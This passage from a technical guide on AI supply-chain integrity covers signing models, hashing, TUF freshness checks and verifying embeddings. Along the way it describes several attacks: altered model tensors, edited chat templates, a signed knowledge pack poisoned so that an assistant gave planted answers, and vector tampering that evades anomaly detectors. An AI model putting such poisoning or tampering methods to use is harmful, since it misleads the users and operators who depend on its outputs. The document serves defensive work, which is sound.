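Fogel and colleagues supply a verifier that follows much the same procedure as above. Its signed manifest lists every model file, any separate memory file, and the version of the main model that the memory belongs to. The verifier accepted the original Qwen model, rejected the altered one and identified exactly the six changed tensors. However, their appendix describes an attacker who can "rewrite and re-sign" the model's files. The verifier stops that attacker only if the user trusts the original publisher's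 key and not the attacker's. It also cannot detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

Verification can also miss small text files, such as chat templates. A chat template arranges the user's messages into the format a model expects, so anyone who edits it can add text to every prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that teams commonly sign a model's weights or its container image but leave templates and other settings unsigned. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the paper's attack, but public model hubs rarely do this because people treat templates as code they can freely edit. A company can still edit its templates if it publishes a new signed release each time.

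Converted models need their own signatures. Many teams run a quantized copy of a model, which stores the parameters as less precise numbers to save memory. The copy's bytes differ from the original's, so users can't verify the copy with the publisher's signature. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". The Coalition for Secure AI proposes that whoever converts the model sign the result. Users then have to trust the converter as well as the publisher.

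### The cost of hashing everything

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Modelstamp, running as one process at about 310 MiB per second, would need about 7 minutes to check it. It reads files in 1 MiB pieces, so even a very large file needs little memory. Dhekne ran the benchmark with the files already in the operating system's cache, so a slow disk or network could add to the time.

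The simplest way to speed this up is to hash several files at once. Eight processes could check the same model in just under a minute if its files were similar in size and the storage could deliver 2.6 GB per second. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a separate digest for each file in larger models partly for this reason, and suggests hashing the largest files in portions.

Hashing speed also depends on the processor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that conventional checking of 10,000 models averaging 50 GB would take 50 to 100 hours. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, four to nine times Modelstamp's speed. At that rate, the 140 GB model would take 50 to 100 seconds. A team should therefore measure SHA-256 speed on its own machines before buying or building anything faster.

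#### Hashing on the GPU

*Sentry* moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. It loads the model into the GPU's memory, divides the parameters into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes many blocks in parallel and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. This suits a GPU, which can do thousands of small calculations at once. An ordinary hash gains little from running on a GPU because each step depends on the one before.

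The layers of a loaded model are scattered across GPU memory, so *Sentry* can copy them into one continuous area before hashing, hash each layer separately, or use a lookup table to hash them where they are. Copying doubles the memory needed, adding 8.6 GB for the largest model tested. Using a lookup table added only 54 MB for that model and was usually the fastest method. Hashing each layer separately is slower, but it can show which layers have changed, which would be useful after fine-tuning that should have altered only a few.

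Hashing GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. Hashing in place on the GPU was 11 to 269 times as fast across the models and hash functions tested, with the largest speedup for SHA3. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions to compute, the speedup was at most about 30 times on the main test GPU and 52 times on a data-centre GPU.

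These comparisons probably overstate the GPU's advantage. The baseline hashed each model sequentially on a machine with a 64-core processor. Some of the gain comes from dividing the model into blocks, which those cores could also have hashed in parallel.

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel, propose a similar system that should work with GPUs from several manufacturers. It can also check a model too big for the GPU's memory by hashing it in portions. They estimate that hashing a 100 GB model would take seconds instead of minutes. This is plausible, although just moving 100 GB from main memory to the GPU takes about 3 seconds at the 32 GB per second they give for a current connection. Their more ambitious figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte would require reading over 1 TB per second, so it could apply only to data already in the memory of a very fast GPU.

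| Design | When and where it hashes | Reported speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhekne | On the ordinary processor, before loading | 307–312 MiB per second | Takes minutes for very large models |
| *Sentry* | On the GPU, after loading | 11 to 269 times its baseline, hashing in place | A program has already parsed the file |
| Spoczynski and Melara | On the GPU, in portions if necessary | 100 GB in "seconds" | Hardware proof of the result depends on future equipment |

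*Sentry*'s limitation is serious for pickle files, because any hidden code would run before *Sentry* computes any digests. *Sentry* is safer with a format such as safetensors, which stores only the parameters and a description of them. *Sentry*'s digests also cover only the parameters, so the template, tokenizer and configuration still need an ordinary check.

#### Datasets that arrive in random order

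Training programs usually shuffle their records, which makes it awkward to check them against a digest that depends on their order. *Sentry* instead hashes each record and adds up the results:

total = h(record 1) + h(record 2) + … + h(record *n*)

*Sentry* computes each record's digest with a hash function h, splits the digest into 16-bit numbers, adds the numbers in matching positions across records and drops any overflow. The total is the same whatever order the records are in, and removing a record only requires subtracting its digest. If the records come from several suppliers, *Sentry* keeps a separate total for each and checks it against that supplier's signature.

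In a test with 40,000 short texts in batches of 32, checking the data took 5% of the preparation time, compared with 76% when the CPU did the work. For 50,000 small images, the share fell from 41% to 13%.

However, the total is complete only after the pipeline has read every record. By then, the model has already trained on them, so a failed check means discarding the work and returning to an earlier checkpoint. A team could instead verify the whole dataset before training, but this requires reading it twice.

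Adding digests is also weaker than hashing them together. An attacker who can insert many records can search for a combination whose digests add up to the right total, and *Sentry*'s 64-byte total is probably too short to prevent this. A signed manifest of the shards avoids that problem.

### The gap between checking a file and using it

Suppose a program spends 7 minutes verifying a 140 GB model, then opens the files again to load them. An attacker who can write to the folder could replace a file after the check but before the program loads it. The program would then run a different model even though every digest matched. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

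Slow checks make the attack easier because the first file the program verifies may wait several minutes before loading. An attacker who controls the storage server does not need good timing, because the server can send the approved bytes for the first read and different bytes for the second.

Programmers can easily create this gap by accident. Spoczynski and Melara aimed to remove the delay between checking a model on one processor and running it on another. Yet their example code for loading a model in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, hashes the file and then passes its path to PyTorch, which reads the file from disk again. As printed, the example also marks the model as verified without comparing its digest to anything if the caller supplies no keys. Trying to load a deliberately altered model would expose this second mistake in a few minutes, and every team should run such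 a test on its own loader.

#### Checking the bytes that the program uses

The most direct remedy is to read each file into memory once, then hash and parse those same bytes. No later change to the file can then affect the result. The program needs enough memory to hold the file it is checking, so it helps to split a large model into files of a few gigabytes.

If that is impractical, the program can take a read-only snapshot of the storage, which preserves the files as they were at one moment, or make a private local copy. It can then verify the snapshot or copy and load from it. The snapshot or copy has to come before the check, because otherwise the files could change after they are checked and before they are copied. The accounts that can write to the shared storage must not be able to change or replace the snapshot. Similarly, the Kubernetes add-on's check is of little use if another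 program can write to the model's folder before the main program reads it.

Another program may be able to change a file's contents while it is open, so keeping the file open between the check and the load is not enough. Some programs also load parts of a large file only when they need them. The lookup tables that Fogel and colleagues studied can work this way, so a model might read an entry hours after the check. A Merkle tree lets the program verify each block as it arrives. On Linux, the fs-verity feature does this within the operating system and makes the protected file read-only.

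*Sentry* hashes parameters in the memory where the GPU will use them. A team could combine this with an ordinary file check before loading, which would protect the parser from tampered files, while the GPU check would cover any later swap.

#### Saving the result of a check

Teams that find verification slow may save the result and skip the check next time. Spoczynski and Melara warn that the saved result can go out of date if someone changes the model, and that attackers may target it directly. Recording only that a path was "verified", along with the file's modification time, would bring back the weakness of timestamps. If a team saves results at all, each one should refer to a snapshot that nobody can change, and the record should be inaccessible to the storage accounts.

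### Tampering after the model has loaded

A file digest cannot detect changes to the copy loaded into memory. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report on this risk by the security company Eclypsium. While a model runs, its parameters depend on the operating system, the graphics drivers, the firmware (software built into hardware) and several other parts of the machine. An attacker who compromises one of these may be able to alter the parameters. The easiest target is the host machine that runs the model.

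Eclypsium gives the example of a model that writes software. A small change in memory could make it more likely to choose an unsafe component or weaken the checks on security certificates. The files on disk would be unchanged, so verifying them again would find nothing, and restarting from them might erase both the change and the evidence of it.

Periodically hashing the parameters in GPU memory could reveal some of these changes, and *Sentry* is fast enough to make this practical. But an attacker who controls the host could also interfere with the hashing program or its report. Spoczynski and Melara hope to address this with hardware that isolates the check and signs its result. They say current equipment can speed up the hashing but cannot yet provide that proof for the GPU. Until it can, operators have to protect the machine itself by keeping its firmware up to date, limiting who can administer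 it and checking at startup that it is running approved software.

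## Rejecting old versions that are validly signed

The rollback to release 41 of the handbook index worked because a signature does not expire on its own. If release 41 passed verification in May, it will still pass in ten years unless the verifier stops trusting the signing key. Distrusting the key would be a clumsy way to retire one release, because it would also retire every other release signed with that key.

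To ensure freshness, the signed metadata must therefore include a version number or an expiry date. The client (the program that fetches and checks a release) also needs something to compare it with, such as a version number it saved earlier or a clock.

### Four attacks on freshness

The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a project that protects software updates, defines four attacks that apply just as well to an index. The examples below assume that release 42 is current.

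| Attack | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Puts release 41 back after the client has loaded release 42 | The assistant returns to the old refund period |
| Freeze | Keeps supplying release 41 so that the client never learns of release 42 | The assistant goes on giving the old refund period |
| Mix-and-match | Combines the index from release 41 with the chunks from release 42 | Searches can return the wrong chunks |
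| Fast-forward | Gets the client to save a version number of 1,000,000 | The client later rejects release 43 as too old |

Datasets face the same attacks. A rollback could bring back training records that reviewers had removed. Mixing shards from two versions could duplicate some records and omit others.

An attacker can carry out rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks using only files that the company signed. A fast-forward attack usually requires a stolen signing key, but the harm can outlast the theft because clients store the inflated version number.

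### The four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing files securely. Work on it began in 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF does not interpret the contents of the files it distributes, so it works for dataset shards as well as programs.

TUF divides signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own metadata file, which contains a version number and an expiry date.

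- Root lists the public keys that clients should trust for each role. Every client comes with a trusted copy of this file.
- Targets lists the size and digest of each file in the release, much like the manifests described so far. This role can delegate part of the list to other teams, which then sign lists of their own.
- Snapshot lists the current version number of every targets file, including the delegated ones.
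- Timestamp gives the version number of the current snapshot file and its digest. An automated process signs a new timestamp file at short intervals, perhaps daily.

The timestamp key has to stay on a connected machine, where an intruder is most likely to reach it. TUF recommends keeping the other three roles' keys offline, and any role can require signatures from several keys.

Someone who steals only the timestamp key cannot approve a changed index, because that requires the targets key. The thief could, however, prolong a freeze by signing new timestamp files that point to an old snapshot, until the snapshot file expired. The specification calls the risk from this key "minimal", but the risk depends on the snapshot's expiry date. If snapshot files were valid for a year, the thief could freeze clients for most of that year.

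### The order of a client's checks

| Step | What the client does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records the time once, for use in every expiry check | Files expiring in the middle of an update |
| 2 | Fetches each newer root file in turn, and checks that its number is exactly one higher and that enough old and new keys signed it | Forged keys, and rollback to old keys |
| 3 | Checks that the latest root file has not expired | Freeze |
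| 4 | Deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files if the keys for either role have changed | Lasting harm from a fast-forward attack |
| 5 | Checks the timestamp file's signature, that its number is higher than the saved one, and that the snapshot number it gives has not fallen | Forgery and rollback |
| 6 | Checks that the timestamp file has not expired | Freeze |
| 7 | Checks the snapshot file's signature, and that its digest and number match the timestamp file | Forgery and mix-and-match |
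| 8 | Checks that no targets file has a lower number than before or has disappeared from the snapshot | Rollback |
| 9 | Checks that the snapshot file has not expired | Freeze |
| 10 | Checks each targets file's signature, its match with the snapshot and its expiry date | Forgery, mix-and-match and freeze |
| 11 | Downloads the files and compares their digests with the targets file | Tampering and mix-and-match |

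The client saves each new timestamp, snapshot or targets file only after that file has passed its checks.

Step 2 lets a client catch up after a long time offline. If the company has changed its root keys three times, the client follows the changes in order, checking each time that the new keys were signed with the old ones. The company therefore has to keep every old root file available.

Step 4 removes the inflated version numbers left by a fast-forward attack. The client still rejects old releases, because they depend on a timestamp or snapshot file signed with a key it no longer trusts.

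### A client that holds version 12

Suppose the company also publishes an index of its product manuals. One team signs the list of text files, and another signs the list of index files. For simplicity, both lists and the snapshot use the release number as their version number. The company signs a new timestamp file every day, and each expires after seven days. On day 0, a client installs release 12 and saves timestamp file 80.

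On day 1, an attacker who controls the download server offers a complete copy of release 9, including timestamp file number 52. Every signature is valid, but the client has 80 stored as the latest number, so it rejects the file and reports a rollback attack. The expiry date would probably have caught this too, unless the company had published releases 9 to 12 within a week. If the attacker instead sends the current timestamp file with the snapshot from release 9, the snapshot's digest doesn't match the one in the timestamp file.

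The attacker then answers every request with timestamp file number 80 until day 10. For the first week this looks normal, since a client that asks twice in one day would also get the same file twice. On day 7 the file expires, and the client should report a possible freeze attack. If the company had published release 13 on day 2, the client would have used outdated manuals for five days without warning. A shorter expiry period would reduce this time, but the client would also raise an alarm whenever the daily signing job stayed broken for longer than that period.

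A programmer could easily miss this freeze. In TUF's update procedure, the client stops without an error if the new timestamp file has the same version number as the saved one, and this step comes before the expiry check. Elsewhere, the specification forbids clients from trusting expired files, so the client must also check the expiry date of the file it already holds.

On day 11, the attacker lets the current timestamp and snapshot files through, along with the text from release 12 and the index from release 11, each with its own genuine signed list. The snapshot gives version 12 for both lists, so the client rejects the index list from release 11. If the attacker sends the correct list with the old index file, the file's digest doesn't match the one in the list. Without the snapshot, a newly installed client could accept the release 12 text with the release 11 index, because it has no saved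 version numbers and both lists have valid signatures.

Under TUF, the application decides what happens after an alarm. The company might let its assistant keep answering from release 12 while someone investigates, but delay a training run because repeating one is expensive.

### Adapting TUF to a pipeline

Users of a very large repository may have to download a lot of freshness metadata. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos studied public collections with tens of thousands of software projects and found that earlier rollback protections would have made each user download metadata totaling two to three times the size of an average package every month. A company with a handful of indexes would have only a few small metadata files, so download size shouldn't be an obstacle.

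A pipeline may need to record more than digests and version numbers. TUF lets publishers add their own fields to the signed entry for each file. *Tool release metadata v1*, from the open-source project Morphir, uses these fields to describe Morphir's tools and leaves signatures, expiry and rollback protection to TUF. A publisher could record an index's embedding model in the same way.

TUF also assumes that the client already knows which repository to trust. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that TUF cannot establish which of several registries is authoritative for a given name. A company that downloads models from several hubs therefore has to specify the right source for each model itself.

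### Signed knowledge packs on a Raspberry Pi

Some devices rarely or never connect to a network, so they can't download a new timestamp file every day. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tests a simpler set of checks for them. The devices receive updates as "knowledge packs", signed bundles of documents with a ready-made search index, which someone could carry to the device on a memory stick.

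The researchers ran a question-answering assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with its software cut off from the network. The pack held 950 passages from Wikipedia articles. Its manifest listed SHA-256 digests and carried an Ed25519 signature.

One experiment compared two verifiers. The basic one checked the digests and accepted a signature from any key in its trust store. The layered one also required a sequence number higher than the installed pack's, an expiry date in the future, a signing key that the publisher had not revoked, and an embedding model that matched the one on the device. Each verifier received eleven packs: a valid update, nine attacks, and a poisoned pack with a valid signature.

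| Pack | Basic verifier | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack built for another embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
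| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with a modified passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Poisoned pack signed with the current key | Accepted | Accepted |

The basic verifier accepted six of the nine attacks, and the layered one rejected all nine. Verifying the valid pack took a median of 4.55 ms with the extra checks and 4.53 ms without them. A larger pack would take longer to hash, but the extra checks would still only compare a few short values. Computing the embeddings on the device took about 29 minutes, so it makes sense to build packs elsewhere and only verify them on arrival.

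Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested the layered verifier only on attacks it was meant to stop, so its perfect score does not show how it would handle others. They also work for a company that develops commercial software in this area, although they have released their code and data.

#### The flaw in the first verifier

A serious flaw in the first version of the layered verifier let it accept packs signed with a revoked key. The verifier accepted a signature from any key in the trust store, which still included the revoked key, and then checked whether the publisher had revoked the key named in the manifest. An attacker with the revoked key could therefore pass both checks by signing a pack with it and naming the current key in the manifest.

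The researchers found this flaw during a review. They changed the verifier to check the signature only with the named key, added the attack to their tests and reran all the update tests. Anyone writing a similar verifier should test for this attack too, because a test with a correctly labelled revoked key would not reveal the flaw.

#### The poisoned pack

To make the poisoned pack, the researchers picked 30 questions that the assistant had answered correctly with a 3-billion-parameter model. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the result as a newer release.

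Both verifiers accepted the pack, as the researchers expected. The number of correct answers fell from 30 out of 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different answer to one. The assistant puts the three best-matching passages into each prompt, and on average 2.9 of them were poisoned.

Checks on the answers did little to help. One check withheld an answer if the best passage's similarity to the question was below 0.50, but the poisoned passages repeated the questions and so scored 0.80 on average. Two other checks tested whether the retrieved passages contained or supported the answer. They stopped only one of the 14 planted answers because the poisoned passages supported the other 13.

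The poisoned passages made up nearly 14% of the new pack and followed a template, so a human reviewer might well have noticed them. The experiment shows that a publisher has to review new content before signing it, because a verifier with perfect freshness checks would still accept a new, validly signed pack that contains poisoned passages. It does not show how few such passages an attacker would need.

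### What freshness checks depend on

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list several assumptions they did not test. An attacker must not be able to reset the saved sequence number, and the device must save it correctly even if it crashes during an update. Checking expiry dates also requires a correct clock.

#### Version state that an attacker cannot reset

If the client saves its version number in the storage it is checking, an attacker can restore an old number along with the old files. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) illustrates this with a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN and keeps the count on disk. An attacker can get more guesses by crashing the machine and restoring an earlier copy of the disk, which looks to the program like an ordinary crash.

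Encrypting a counter doesn't stop a storage provider from passing off old data as current. *Opal* (2026), which describes a private memory store for personal AI assistants, explains that the provider could put back an old encrypted counter together with the data that matches it. In *Opal*, the user's device supplies the current counter with each request, and the server rejects the request unless that counter is exactly one higher than the last one on record.

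Many pipeline jobs have no saved state because they run in containers that start from the same image every time. TUF's rollback checks then have nothing to compare with, so an attacker can offer any old release that has not expired. The company could put a minimum release number in the job's deployment settings and raise it with each release, as long as the storage accounts can't edit those settings.

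A client also has to keep its saved timestamp file after it expires. VMware's *Testing a Tricky Edge Case in a TUF Client* describes a test where the saved file expires on day 7 and the client next updates between days 7 and 21. The client must still compare the new file's version number with the expired one's. If it discarded the expired file, an attacker could wait a week and then offer an older file with a later expiry date, perhaps one from when the company used longer expiry periods.

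#### A trustworthy clock

An attacker who can set a client's clock back can make an expired release look current. A client with a wrong clock can still use version numbers to reject releases older than the one it has, but not to detect that someone is withholding newer ones. TUF's specification notes that many users' clocks seem to be wrong and leaves the problem open. A client can limit the damage by saving the latest time it has seen and raising an alarm if the clock later shows an earlier one.

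#### Saving state correctly

A client can detect a rollback and still be harmed by it if it saves the rejected file. The tough library, a TUF client from Amazon Web Services, had this bug (CVE-2025-2888). It saved each new timestamp file before checking whether the file pointed to an older snapshot, according to GitHub's advisory *tough timestamp metadata is cached when it fails snapshot rollback check* (2025).

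Suppose the client in the earlier example has saved timestamp file number 80, which points to snapshot 12. It then receives number 95, which has a valid signature but points to snapshot 11. An affected version of tough would correctly reject number 95 as a rollback but still save it as trusted. When the genuine file number 81 arrived, tough would reject it too, because 81 is lower than 95. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2888* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says that updates stay blocked until someone clears the cache.

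The bug, which INCIBE rates as medium severity, blocked valid updates but did not let old ones in. The same release of tough also fixed a bug that could let old files through. AWS's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0 (Multiple CVEs)* (2025) says the library could miss rollbacks when the publisher had delegated part of the file list to other roles.

An earlier bug in go-tuf, another client library, was worse. According to AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, go-tuf ignored its saved files for every role except root and compared each new version number with zero, so every number passed. Like tough, it also saved files before it had finished checking them.

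A team can catch such bugs by sending its client a bad update and then a good one, and checking that the client rejects the first and installs the second. GitHub credits the TUF-Conformance project, which tests TUF clients, with finding the bug in tough.

A crash during an update can also leave the saved sequence number and the installed pack mismatched. Suppose a device's saved number is 11 and it is updating to pack 13. If it saves 13 and crashes before installing the pack, a verifier that accepts only higher numbers will refuse pack 13 when the device restarts. If it installs the pack first and crashes before saving the number, it will still accept an old copy of pack 12. The device should record the number and the active pack in a single operation that either completes or has no effect.

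### Hardware counters

A monotonic counter is a number that can go up but never down. When special hardware keeps the counter, even someone who controls the whole disk can't restore an old value. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how several earlier systems tie stored data to one. At each update, the program computes the digest of every file, hashes those digests together into an overall digest D, reads the counter value c and signs the result:

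seal = Sign( H( D ‖ c ) )

The program can leave this seal on untrusted storage. When it next reads the data, it checks the signature, compares the seal's counter value with the hardware's, and then checks the files against D. Suppose the hardware counter is now 12 and an attacker restores the entire disk from a copy made when it was 9. The old seal has a valid signature, but its counter value is 9, so the program rejects it.

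An attacker might also crash the machine repeatedly at chosen moments to try to leave behind a half-finished update that matches the next counter value. The system that Burke and colleagues built therefore raises the counter by two after a crash, which makes anything prepared for the skipped value useless.

Not every machine has such a counter. Early versions of Intel's SGX, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, included one, but the newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not have one. Programs on those platforms can use a separate security chip or a remote counter service instead.

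Contacting a remote counter after every write would be slow, so *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for isolated virtual machines, groups writes into batches called epochs. An attacker can undo only the writes that the counter service has not yet confirmed. The safer mode pauses new writes during confirmation and risks losing at most one epoch, while the faster mode risks losing up to two. A pipeline that publishes an index once a week could wait for confirmation each time.

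Counters can also protect a model during training. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training on private data, hashes each new batch of data together with the previous result:

history(n) = H( history(n − 1) ‖ data(n) )

Omitting, altering or reordering a batch changes the final value. *MammothDP* stores this value with the model and its remaining privacy budget, which limits how much the model's outputs can reveal about the people in the data. Without rollback protection, someone could restore an earlier state and use the same budget again. The system still needs a trusted copy of the latest value, as it would with a counter.

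A counter can reveal a rollback but can't restore the missing data. Chu and colleagues point out that detection alone turns a rollback into a denial of service, because the program stops and has nothing current to load. Their system copies disk writes to other machines so that it can recover. It slowed most test workloads by no more than 19% but cut a simulated mail server's throughput by 71%. A company that already keeps verified copies of its releases elsewhere can restore from them.

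Most pipelines don't need a hardware counter if the checking machine can save the version number on a disk that the attacker can't write to. A hardware counter makes sense when the company doesn't trust whoever runs the machine, such as a cloud provider.

### Public append-only logs

A counter protects only the machine that uses it. A new client can't learn from it which release is current, and it doesn't show the publisher that a thief has signed a second release 42 and sent it to a single customer. A public append-only log, such as Sigstore's, can help with both problems. The publisher logs every release and clients reject any release that isn't in the log, so a thief has to log the forged release, where the publisher can find it.

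The log is a Merkle tree that only grows. Its operator can give clients a short proof that the tree with a new root still contains everything in the tree with the old root. A client that saves the last root it saw can therefore tell if someone has removed or changed an entry.

An attacker can still show a client an old copy of the log, from before release 42. Burke and colleagues describe a similar attack on an administrator who is choosing a version to restore: the storage returns an old list of versions with its matching old seal, and both pass verification. Their system prevents this by including the log's root in the data it seals with the current counter value. Its log also records deliberate returns to an earlier version, so the program can tell them from attacks. In their tests, these measures added less than 5% to the time of complex software builds.

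Clients without a counter can check the roots they have seen against each other's, or require a recent signature on the root. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a release log in which a group of parties jointly signs each entry, so that a thief with a single key can't add an entry.

A shared record can also protect Git branches and tags, which are names that can be moved from one commit to another. Signing a commit does not show which commit a branch should point to, so someone who controls the server could move the branch back to an older, validly signed commit. *On omitting commits and committing omissions* proposes that developers store signed records of where each branch and tag points on the server. A developer who downloads the project can then compare the branch with the latest record.

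## Checking that embeddings and indexes match their text

An embeddings file can have the right digest, version number and expiry date and still hold vectors that don't match the text. This matters because a search compares only vectors. The pipeline embeds the customer's question with the same model that it used for the chunks, then ranks the chunks by the angle θ between each chunk's vector and the question's. Most systems compute the cosine of the angle, which gives the same order:

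cos θ = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Here q is the question's vector, v is the chunk's vector, q · v is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖q‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

Suppose a customer asks how long refunds are available. The vector for the handbook's refund chunk is 40° from the question's vector, and the vector for the exchange chunk is 43° away. If a mistake or an attacker moves the refund chunk's vector 5° farther from the question's, to 45°, the exchange chunk ranks first. A reviewer who reads both chunks will find nothing wrong, because the text hasn't changed.

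### Stale vectors and mixed models

Most mismatches are probably accidents. The table shows four common ones.

| What went wrong | What users notice | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The text changed but its vector did not | The chunk appears for questions about its old content, not its new content | The text's digest differs from the one recorded with the vector |
| Old chunks remained after an edit | Answers mix old and new versions | The index contains chunk IDs that the current document doesn't have |
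| The text is gone but its vector remains | Search returns an empty result or deleted text | The vector's ID has no source text |
| Vectors come from two embedding models | An error if the vectors differ in length, otherwise worse results and no error | The recorded model revision differs from the one that embeds the questions |

These checks only work if the pipeline records the chunk's ID, the text's digest and the exact model revision when it computes each vector.

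An outdated vector does little harm if the edit was small. Changing the refund period from 60 to 30 days hardly moves the chunk's embedding, so searches using the old vector still retrieve the chunk, and the language model reads the new text. But if the chunk changes subject, for example from returns by post to returns in a shop, customers who ask about shops won't find it.

Leftover chunks are most dangerous after small edits. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a memory store that holds both "the service runs on port 8000" and a later entry with port 8080. The two embeddings are nearly identical, so a search returns both and gives no basis for choosing between them. In one setting, a classifier trained to detect such contradictions let stale facts through 25% to 60% of the time. The paper concludes that a new fact should replace an old one when both concern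 the same subject and relation, however similar their embeddings are. For a handbook, the document ID and version can identify which text to replace.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting all of a document's chunks after an edit, then splitting, embedding and inserting the new text. This leaves no old chunks behind, even if the new version has fewer of them. But a query that runs between the deletion and the insertion will find neither version, and some distributed databases take a while to make new vectors searchable. Building the new index separately and switching to it once it is complete avoids both problems.

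Re-embedding a whole document for one changed word is wasteful. In a simulation for *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), this took an average of 4.35 embeddings per edit, while re-embedding only the edited chunk took one. A pipeline can get most of this saving by comparing the digests of the new and old chunks and reusing the vectors of any that match. The saving disappears if an added sentence shifts every later chunk boundary.

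#### Changing the embedding model

Two models can produce vectors of the same length that mean different things. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) embedded a collection with version 1.5 of a model, then searched it with questions embedded by version 1.5 and by version 1. The two searches shared 48% to 64% of their top ten results for the BGE model family and none for GTE, whose architecture had changed between versions.

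The experiment used one model to embed the questions and another to embed the documents. An interrupted upgrade can also leave vectors from two models in the same index, so that some chunks become hard to find while others work normally. A few test questions might miss this, but counting the vectors recorded under each model revision would reveal it. That record needs more than the model's name. *Signed but Steerable* recommends that the signed manifest also cover the tokenizer, the length at which the program cuts off long texts, and the steps that turn the model's output into a single vector, since changing any of these can change the embeddings.

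The reliable fix is to embed everything again, which would cost almost nothing for a small collection such as a support handbook. For 138 million documents, Li and colleagues report that it takes over 10 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or costs between $166 and $1,079 through OpenAI's paid service, depending on the model.

Teams with very large collections can postpone re-embedding when they change models. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) trains a small transformation that converts the new model's query vectors into the old model's space. It recovered 95% to 99% of the search quality of full re-embedding and added less than 10 microseconds per query. But reusing the old index "defers, never avoids" re-encoding, according to the subtitle of *When the Bill Falls* (2026). The transformation can also alter every search, so it belongs in the signed manifest.

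### VectorPin

The recorded digest and model revision will reveal accidental mismatches, but someone who can write to the database can change them along with the vector. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. None had a built-in way to check that a vector was unaltered, to flag unusual vectors on arrival, or to attach signed provenance. The first five control who can log in and can encrypt connections. pgvector gets both features from PostgreSQL, the database it extends, while FAISS is a library and leaves them to the program that uses it. The survey did not count checks that operators can add themselves.

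Looking for statistically unusual vectors is not a dependable substitute. Wanger tested two standard anomaly detectors against insiders who hide data in vectors by changing them slightly. With OpenAI's embedding model, the detectors easily caught crude changes, such as adding the same offset to every vector. They missed small rotations with every model and collection tested, including a collection of 16,763 chunks on which they did no better than guessing. An attacker who knew how the detectors worked could also evade them while keeping the cosine similarity to the original vector above 0.99.

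Wanger's alternative, VectorPin, attaches a signed record called a pin to each vector. In version 1 of the protocol, a pin has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `v` | Protocol version |
| `model`, `model_hash` | The embedding model's name and, optionally, its digest |
| `source_hash` | SHA-256 digest of the source text |
| `vec_hash` | SHA-256 digest of the vector's bytes |
| `vec_dtype`, `vec_dim` | Number format (32-bit or 64-bit) and number of dimensions |
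| `ts` | Timestamp |
| `extra` | Optional details, such as the record's ID |
| `kid` | ID of the signing key |
| `sig` | Ed25519 signature over every field except `kid` and `sig` |

VectorPin converts the text to a standard Unicode form before hashing it, because programs can encode the same accented letter in different ways. It also uses a fixed byte order for the vector and writes the signed fields in one canonical form, as with a signed manifest.

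The verifier reports each kind of failure separately:

| Result | Meaning | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| `VECTOR_TAMPERED` | The vector's digest doesn't match the pin | Someone changed the vector after signing |
| `SOURCE_MISMATCH` | The text's digest doesn't match the pin | An edit without re-embedding, or altered text |
| `MODEL_MISMATCH` | The pin names an unexpected model | A vector from before a model upgrade |
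| `SHAPE_MISMATCH` | The vector has the wrong number of dimensions | A vector from another model |
| `SIGNATURE_INVALID` | The signature doesn't match the pin | A forged or edited pin |
| `UNKNOWN_KEY` | The verifier has no such key | An attacker's key, or a new key that the verifier lacks |
| `UNSUPPORTED_VERSION` | The verifier can't read this version | Outdated software |

Wanger recommends removing a tampered vector from search until the pipeline has rebuilt it from the source. If the source text has changed, the pipeline should re-embed it before signing the new vector. Wanger suggests that a source mismatch may require only a new pin, but signing the old vector with the changed text's digest would certify the stale vector that the check caught.

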